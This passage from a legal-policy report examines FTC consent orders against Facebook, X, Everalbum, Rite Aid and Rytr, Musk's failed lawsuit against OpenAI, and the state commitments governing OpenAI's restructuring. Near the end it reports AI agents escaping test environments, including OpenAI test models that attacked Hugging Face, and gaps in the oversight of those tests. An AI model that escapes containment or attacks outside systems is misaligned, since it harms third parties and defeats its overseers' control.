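Dishman recounts that Zuckerberg called the structural changes "even more important" than the penalty, and that the company hoped they would become "a model for the industry". The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that it left Facebook's business model alone and protected its executives from liability for past breaches. His first objection has held up well, because the order controls how Facebook decides to use personal data but still lets the company earn its money from it.

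Because the settlement included a penalty, it went to a federal court. Judge Timothy Kelly approved it in April 2020, although he found the alleged conduct stunning and doubted that existing law was adequate. He deferred to the government's judgement, as judges usually do. The FTC then issued the new terms as its own order.

That last step became important on 3 May 2023, when the FTC moved to tighten the order without Facebook's consent. The FTC said the assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme, and that the company, by then renamed Meta, had misled parents about whom their children could contact in Messenger Kids. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of anyone under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta argued that this broke the bargain it had paid $5 billion for. It asked Kelly to intervene, but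 he ruled in November 2023 that he had no power over changes to the agency's own order. In March 2024 another judge refused to halt the proceeding while Meta challenged the FTC's constitutional structure.

Meta's 2020 order was still in force in May 2026. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which seeks to end a similar order, X Corp. tells the FTC that releasing X would not require it to "rethink Meta's". The petition describes the 2023 charges against Meta only as allegations, which suggests that the FTC had not ruled on them after three years. An agency can reopen its own order more freely than the judge could reopen Microsoft's decree, but the FTC has been slow to do so in Meta's case.

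### Twitter and the change of owner

Twitter also violated an FTC order, imposed in 2011 after hackers broke into its systems. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. The company disclosed this itself in October 2019. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order for another twenty years. Five months later Elon Musk bought the company, which is now X Corp.

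Musk's purchase of Twitter tested whether a consent order can hold under an owner who dislikes it. The executives in charge of privacy, security and compliance resigned within weeks. Musk wanted outside journalists to have full access to internal records for the "Twitter Files", a series of articles about how the company had moderated posts. The FTC asked which journalists had received access, and X Corp. describes such questions as government interference with speech. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that employees had protected users' private messages by limiting the journalists' access despite Musk's instruction. By her account, employees who knew about the order upheld it before the FTC could act.

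X asked a court in 2023 to release it from the order and lost. In a May 2026 petition to the FTC, X argues that the order binds "a company that no longer exists", duplicates other privacy laws and has diverted close to $17 million to paperwork. X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters, and that its assessor found no material breach in the two years to May 2025. It also says the order takes engineers away from innovation at a group of companies that includes Musk's AI developer, xAI.

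An Iowa-led group of 12 states supports the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and 14 other organisations oppose it, and EFF, a digital rights group, argues that X should not escape the order by changing its name. In a letter of 22 July, three senators wrote that Musk "knew what he was buying" when he bought the company (Senator Markey's office, *Letter to FTC on X Petition*, 2026). This is a good point, since a buyer can lower its offer to allow for the order. X's claim of good compliance also partly weakens its case, because the order requires the programme that the assessor praised. The petition was still undecided on 9 July, when Swift's *US FTC fields ideologically charged comments for X privacy petition* (2026) described the comments.

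### Orders to destroy models

If a company trains a model on photographs it had no right to use, it loses little by deleting them afterwards, because the model keeps what it learned from them. The FTC has responded by ordering companies to delete the model too, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The agency first did this in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, but that company was already bankrupt.

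The first real test was Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored people's photographs. It told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who for a long time could not turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photographs to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The FTC's order, final in May 2021, imposed no fine. It required Everalbum to obtain users' consent before using their faces this way, to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, and to delete every model it had developed with users' photographs.

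By then Everalbum had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. When the FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, the company said it had launched a new recognition model the previous September that used no data from Ever users. That is the company's own account, but it suggests that the order harmed the company much less than the word "destroy" implies. The company lost old models but kept its business and whatever its engineers had learned from building those models.

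Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW (formerly Weight Watchers), was meant for children as young as eight. The government said the sign-up process encouraged young children to claim they were at least 13, and that WW collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. A settlement in March 2022 required WW to delete the data and any algorithms it had built with it. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which was possible for a first offence because the case came under COPPA. A federal court entered the settlement, so disobeying it would be contempt. WW shut Kurbo down later that year, leaving little for outsiders to check.

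The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was about how the company used a model. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of earlier theft or other misconduct. The system used poor photographs, and Rite Aid had not properly tested its accuracy. Within five days, it matched one suspect to customers more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to California. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC found that false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

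The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and tell outside firms that had received them to do the same. If it later used any similar biometric system, it had to test the system for accuracy and bias before using it and regularly afterwards, tell customers about it, investigate their complaints, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. These are among the most detailed duties on the use of AI in any American settlement, but Rite Aid never had to follow the testing rules. It said it had stopped using the technology in 2020, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban was due to end.

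There is therefore little evidence about compliance in any of the three cases, and the FTC does not routinely publish the reports that companies send it. The remedy would also be much harder to apply to a large language model. An order to delete anything built "in whole or in part" from the wrong data could cost a developer billions of dollars, even if only a small share of the training data was tainted. A developer would fight that order instead of signing it, and the FTC would probably have to accept a weaker remedy.

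### The review of past orders and the Rytr case

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. Holland & Knight (2026) quote the passage in full.

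The first order to be set aside was the one against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant with a function for writing customer reviews. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the reviews contained specific details that the user had not supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if the user published them. Some subscribers had produced very large numbers of them. The complaint charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive, and with an unfair practice. The order imposed no fine. It banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials, but did not restrict the rest of its writing assistant. Three commissioners approved the order on 16 December 2024, and Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

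Ferguson became chairman the next month, and in March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order. By then only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint never described a violation of Section 5. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in three recognised situations, and the FTC found that none of them fitted:

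1. The company supplies deceptive marketing material itself. The complaint said only that Rytr's customers might create some.
2. The product is inherently deceptive. The complaint accepted that Rytr's tool could produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit.
3. The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

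The FTC found that the unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint showed no likely substantial injury and did not properly weigh the tool's benefits. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too. The FTC concluded that an order not based on a violation burdens innovation without protecting anyone.

The 2024 complaint partly answers this objection. Unlike a pencil, the tool invented details of purchases that never happened, and the ban covered only one function, whose output was mostly useless to an honest reviewer. Section 5 also covers practices that are "likely" to cause harm, so the FTC doesn't always have to wait until someone is harmed. But the FTC's evidence was weak. It could not point to a single published fake review, and a court might well have rejected the complaint.

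Under *Local No. 93*, a company's consent can support terms that a court could not have imposed after a trial. In the Rytr decision, however, the FTC looked past the company's consent and considered whether the complaint would have succeeded. Under that approach, the easiest orders to cancel are those that go beyond what the law clearly requires, as most promises about AI safety do.

The procedure gave the order little protection. Unlike a court applying *Rufo*, the FTC may cancel its own order without any change in facts or law, whenever it decides that the public interest requires it. The FTC cites a court ruling that canceling an order requires no stronger case than issuing it did. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived its right to respond within 30 days, which left nobody in the proceeding to defend the order.

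Such reversals are rare. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, quoted by longform.social, say that in the past 25 years the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, "nearly always to modify the order, not to vacate it". They also expect the agency to demand evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair.

### New orders since the reversal

The FTC has kept at least one old order in place despite the review. Earlier in December 2025, the same two commissioners refused to release Scott Zuckerman and his company SpyFone, which had sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from a 2021 order. The order bans them from the surveillance business and requires outside assessments of their data security, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025). Zuckerman had asked to be released in June, and the FTC invited public comments before deciding.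 Unlike Rytr's order, his rested on a complaint that the company had harvested and shared data about real people.

The FTC also continues to issue orders about false claims for AI. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). It had accused them of deceiving customers about an "active listening" marketing service that they said used AI. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the Rytr decision, describes this as a dual approach, in which the agency brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but continues to pursue companies that lie about them.

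That approach may already be changing. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* follows Ferguson from his Rytr dissent to a September 2026 speech in which he said that companies answer for what their AI agents do. By then the FTC had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their test environments. The inquiry is consistent with his dissent because those agents had actually done something, while Rytr's customers only might have. If it leads to consent orders, a complaint about a real incident would give them a firmer basis than the Rytr order had.

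### How well FTC orders hold

FTC orders have been only moderately durable. Facebook and Twitter both broke their first orders, and Facebook's assessor missed the problem. The government eventually made both companies pay, which no American court did to Microsoft, and replaced both orders with stricter ones. X's order has so far outlasted the people who signed it. Orders are most vulnerable when officials change, and a twenty-year order spans at least four presidential elections. Two commissioners were able to end Rytr's order a year after three had approved it. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made such reversals more likely by ending the commissioners' independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* describes. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect enforcement to follow changes of administration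 more closely.

FTC consent orders are more legitimate than the tobacco agreement but less legitimate than the Microsoft decree. The FTC publishes the terms of each order, invites comments before it becomes final and publishes its members' dissents. Congress gave the agency authority over unfair and deceptive practices, though the Rytr case shows how much its members disagree about where that authority ends. No judge reviews an ordinary consent order, and the public sees little of what the assessors find. Presidential control makes an elected official answerable for the orders, but it also makes them easier to undo. An order based on an AI company's lie about safety is therefore likely to last longer than one based on what its model might do.

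## Did Elon Musk's lawsuit change how OpenAI is governed?

The main part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026 without an order, a settlement or a finding on whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. The suit may still have had some influence, because while it was pending OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware probably had more to do with that decision, but the suit made the plan's legal risks easier to see.

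### What Musk claimed and wanted

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, including nearly $10 million after he left the board in February 2018, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023. Musk started a rival AI developer, xAI, in 2023. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, after dropping an earlier one in state court.

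Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient may then use it only for that purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. No gift agreement recorded these terms, so he relied largely on emails. In September 2017, for example, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to staying, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's lawyers said Musk gave the money without conditions.

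His second claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit they received at his expense.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His damages expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. A complete victory would have changed OpenAI far more than the terms the two states negotiated in October 2025.

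### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A company's shareholders can sue if its directors misuse its money, but a charity has no shareholders. Its donors have given their money away, and its beneficiaries are often so numerous that none has a better claim than the rest. OpenAI's beneficiaries are supposed to be all of humanity. Courts also worry that charities would waste their funds on lawyers if anyone with a grievance could sue. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general.

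Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let trustees sue as well, partly because it was impractical to rely on one official. Whether donors could sue was less clear. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, said in 1959 that the person who created a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition says that person can. Between those editions, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's fundraising foundation for failing to appoint a qualified person to an endowed chair in chest surgery.

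Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, relied on these authorities to hold that he could sue as a donor. OpenAI objected that his money came through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money and pass it to charities on the donor's advice. She answered that accepting this objection would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

Musk had much less power than an attorney general. California's law against self-dealing by a charity's directors allows suits only by the attorney general, the charity's current members, directors and officers, and relators, who are private people with the attorney general's permission to sue. Musk was none of these, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his self-dealing claim in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk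 had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the suit as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not reply, Musk named him as a defendant.

Bonta's office refused in April 2025 to make Musk a relator. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the office's letter, which said the request did not serve the public interest and Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". The suspicion was reasonable, because Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets two months earlier. Musk asked again, and in June the office replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

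Founders and donors also have less time to sue than California's attorney general, who has ten years to enforce a charitable trust. A donor has only a few years from when he knew, or should have known, of the breach. Those with the best evidence were usually close to the charity, so they are also the most likely to have noticed a problem early and let the deadline pass.

The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purpose. Relying on attorneys general is also difficult, because they may be slow or unwilling to act and a donor generally cannot force them to.

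### From the first ruling to the verdict

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk could prove that a charitable trust existed, which was not enough for such an unusual order. But much of the ruling helped him. She thought that, if a trust existed, an injunction against breaching it would be in the public interest, and spending tax-subsidised donations on the conversion would do irreparable harm. She offered to try the trust claim in the autumn of 2025, although the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

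Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took the ruling to mean that OpenAI's plan might have "a serious flaw", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely drew a similar conclusion in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*. The judge had accepted in a footnote that Musk could sue, though Lovely thought she had left that question open.

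OpenAI asked the judge to end the case without a trial, and in January 2026 she refused. The evidence included private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) The notes suggested that Musk might have been right about his co-founders' intentions, but they did not establish when he learned of those intentions.

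The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks, according to Local News Matters. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not go past the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports.

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew of the breach, or should have known, before August 2021. OpenAI had strong evidence that he did. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured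 by Microsoft".

Musk answered that Altman had reassured him, and that the subsidiary originally capped investors' returns, which he thought was compatible with a nonprofit. He said he understood what had happened only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. His argument had some basis, since OpenAI had changed gradually and he may not have known how much of it had moved out of the nonprofit. But he had said publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, so he would struggle to persuade a jury that he had no reason to investigate.

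The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed both claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

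Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, or even whether one existed. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", but they had ruled only on timing. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo believed his client would have won if the jurors had reached the trust claim, but there is no way to know whether he would have.

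Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He would probably struggle to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. A win would also more likely lead to a new trial than to an order changing OpenAI.

Musk's separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft may still go ahead. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, though the judge is sceptical (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). After the trial, she said there was "a lot of competition" in the AI industry (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). In another case, against OpenAI and Apple, Musk's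 company has settled with Apple, and a judge will not let OpenAI see the terms (AppleInsider, 2026, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*).

### Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control

OpenAI changed its plans a year before the verdict. In December 2024 it had proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for a valuable stake in it. That was still the plan in mid-April 2025, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

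OpenAI explained the decision to Bonta ten days later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It credited the board's own deliberation, advice from civic leaders, and discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It gave Musk no credit and accused him of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation". OpenAI had reasons for this account, since it was still defending itself against his suit and was writing to an official who could try to block its restructuring.

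The explanation is still plausible. Both attorneys general were reviewing the plan, and either could have challenged it in court without having to prove a right to sue. California also refused to support Musk's case and negotiated with OpenAI separately.

Others besides Musk also urged California to act. The consumer group Public Citizen first asked Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status, then cited Musk's allegations in a second letter, according to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Meta, another rival of OpenAI, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 to oppose the conversion, The Markup (2025) reported. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's reversal came less than four weeks after that petition but two months after the judge's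 ruling, which suggests that the ruling alone did not cause it.

But there are good reasons to think the suit helped. OpenAI admitted in its letter that investors had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon. Delay therefore put that money at risk, and Gonzalez Rogers had just offered to hold a trial on the conversion that autumn. Her ruling also showed both attorneys general that a federal judge took the legal objection seriously.

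Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February may also have mattered. If the nonprofit sold its control of OpenAI, it would need to receive a fair price, and anyone could now compare that price with the bid. The coalition cited the bid when it asked Bonta to have the charity's assets properly valued. Once the nonprofit was keeping control, OpenAI was able to argue in the letter that the bid was irrelevant.

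A group of former OpenAI employees also used the suit to argue for the nonprofit's role, filing a brief supporting Musk that called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". A few weeks later, OpenAI quoted those words to Bonta to defend its own structure.

The attorneys general might well have insisted on nonprofit control without Musk, though perhaps later or less firmly. His suit produced no enforceable promise. Nonprofit control rests on the terms the two states obtained when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the dismissal of his suit left those terms in place. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff had called them "a hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

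Critics also doubt that the nonprofit has much real control. Murray and Andhov note that it owns 26% of the new company and formally controls it, but they regard OpenAI as, in practice, a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. They point to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman but had to take him back within five days under pressure from Microsoft and the staff.

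### Private interests and the letter to the SEC

The trial made public how much OpenAI's leaders stood to gain from the for-profit company. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2017, while the founders were debating OpenAI's structure, he wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A confidential settlement would probably have kept such evidence from the public, though it does not prove that he broke a trust.

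Altman's investments outside OpenAI raise a different problem, because he could profit personally when OpenAI does business with a company he partly owns. On 12 May 2026, during the trial, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote about this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company prepares to sell shares to the public. They warned that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of the shares, because the funds hold investments that track the whole market.

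Musk may have had little to do with the letter. The attorneys general relied on reports about Altman's holdings, and their main concern was the coming share sale. They asked only for disclosure, so if the SEC agrees, investors will learn about Altman's conflicts of interest, but he will be free to keep them. The attorney general could go further under California's self-dealing law, which Musk could not use and which lets a court remedy an improper transaction.

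## What did California and Delaware obtain from OpenAI, and has it held?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power over OpenAI's nonprofit that Musk lacked. In October 2025 they used it to obtain about 20 commitments in return for not opposing the company's restructuring. The structure they negotiated is still in place more than a year later. It is much harder to tell whether the structure has made OpenAI more careful, because most of what the commitments cover happens in private.

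### Why OpenAI needed the two states

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states supervise it. California supervises nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum. The Delaware Department of Justice says the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries.

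Delay alone could have cost OpenAI its investors' money, so both officials had leverage without having to win a case, or even start one.

Under OpenAI's abandoned first plan, the nonprofit would only have run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 that lasted more than a year. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, and focused on whether the safety mission would take priority, whether the nonprofit would have control and whether it was getting a fair deal.

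### Who owns and controls OpenAI now

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That duty is weak on its own, because the board decides how to weigh the two (Claims Journal, 2026) and only shareholders can sue if it weighs them badly.

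The foundation holds two kinds of stock. Its ordinary shares made up about 26% of the company and were worth roughly $130 billion at the time of the deal. Its Class N stock lets it appoint the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a coalition critical of OpenAI, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

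The nonprofit also gave things up. OpenAI had previously capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit. The caps have been replaced with a warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI had also reserved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls this "a poignant loss", though it judges the final deal much better than the first plan.

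### What OpenAI promised

The memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs, most of which describe how the foundation will control the company. Under paragraph 2, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, as long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock.

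Paragraph 8, the most unusual, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not the financial interests of shareholders. If delaying a model for three months would cost $2 billion in sales, the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the gain in safety, but OpenAI's board may not consider the loss to shareholders at all. The rule doesn't cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Even on safety, a director could still argue that the company needs the $2 billion to pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

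Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation rather than the company:

- It oversees safety and security in both the development and the release of models, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area (paragraph 9).
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors (paragraph 10). The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
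- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds (paragraph 11).

Most of these powers were not new. Shortly after the deal, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing role, Fortune (2025) reported. The main change was that paragraph 11 requires OpenAI to warn the attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority, so OpenAI can no longer weaken the committee quietly.

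Other paragraphs are meant to make the foundation more independent and OpenAI more open. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the foundation's board (14). The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year (17), and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter (18). The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of its Class N rights (19), and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to study such a change (20).

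Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not put this promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, which would be necessary to bind the company legally, according to Not For Private Gain.

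Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments through its Statement of No Objection, but it did not ask OpenAI to keep both headquarters in California, as paragraph 1 of the memorandum requires, or to give notice before moving them. In reviewing the deal, California's attorney general relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told the office, while Delaware had an independent adviser, Moelis, analyse the transaction. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Delaware's announcement doesn't give Moelis's conclusion, so the public can't tell whether the price was fair.

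### How firmly the memorandum binds OpenAI

Disputes over the memorandum go to a San Francisco court (paragraph 24), but it is a contract with no stated penalty, so OpenAI has little to fear from a first breach. Neither side can end the memorandum alone (paragraph 27), but a future attorney general who disliked it could agree with OpenAI to end it without a judge's approval. The Rytr case at the Federal Trade Commission showed how quickly new officials can cancel a settlement when they don't have to hear from anyone else.

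Another weakness is that the only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The for-profit company has not promised anything in its own name, although most of the commitments are about what it will do. If the company broke one, the attorney general would probably have to act against the nonprofit for failing to control it.

The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Paragraph 8 covers everything the committee does, but that doesn't clarify the phrase, because the committee's approval right applies to actions "relating to safety and security". The committee's powers come from a September 2024 resolution and a contract between the foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. It is unclear, for example, whether a military contract would need the committee's approval.

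OpenAI has already interpreted an unclear safety promise in its own favour. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. That reading may well be right, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met it. It could do the same with the phrase "safety and security".

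The mission's wording adds to the difficulty. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". A court might read the mission more broadly, because Delaware's announcement describes it as including the "safe development" of AGI. Still, a judge applying paragraph 8 would have to decide what a mission to benefit humanity requires in a specific case, such as a particular security test.

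The states also accepted notice where they might have asked for a veto. If the foundation planned to give up control, the attorney general would have 21 days to persuade it not to or to ask a court to stop it, which is very little time to prepare a case. Under paragraph 20, the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. This helps somewhat, because OpenAI cannot use up the time by sending an incomplete notice.

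The foundation controls the board and has the right to approve changes only while it holds the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the foundation's own board decides whether to give up that stock. Without it, the foundation could no longer prevent the company from rewriting its mission. Giving up the stock would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get notice but would have no right to refuse.

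California has a way around many of these problems. Paragraph 22 makes the state's promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having disclosed every important fact, and paragraph 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. The attorney general could therefore sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duties, or challenge the restructuring itself if OpenAI had hidden something. But a deal becomes harder to undo as more investors buy shares in reliance on it. The more realistic threat is a suit over how the directors are using their powers, for example if they fail to stop a dangerous release.

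### What the committee has done

The best evidence about the committee comes from Musk's suit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter said nobody at OpenAI resisted. This testimony partly answers the criticism from Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. But the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. It had much the same powers before the restructuring, so both requests may have come before the memorandum.

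The arrangement faced its first serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The committee could have intervened if it had known of the danger, because paragraph 9 also covers how OpenAI develops models, and decisions about how to test and supervise them are plainly about safety and security. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, since the models were still unreleased.

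It is not clear that the committee knew. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity weeks before the disclosure and advised that stopping the test "was not required". If they did not tell the committee, its approval right was useless when it was most needed. If they did, the committee allowed the tests to continue. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. That role is proper, but the investigation should also cover whether the committee itself failed.

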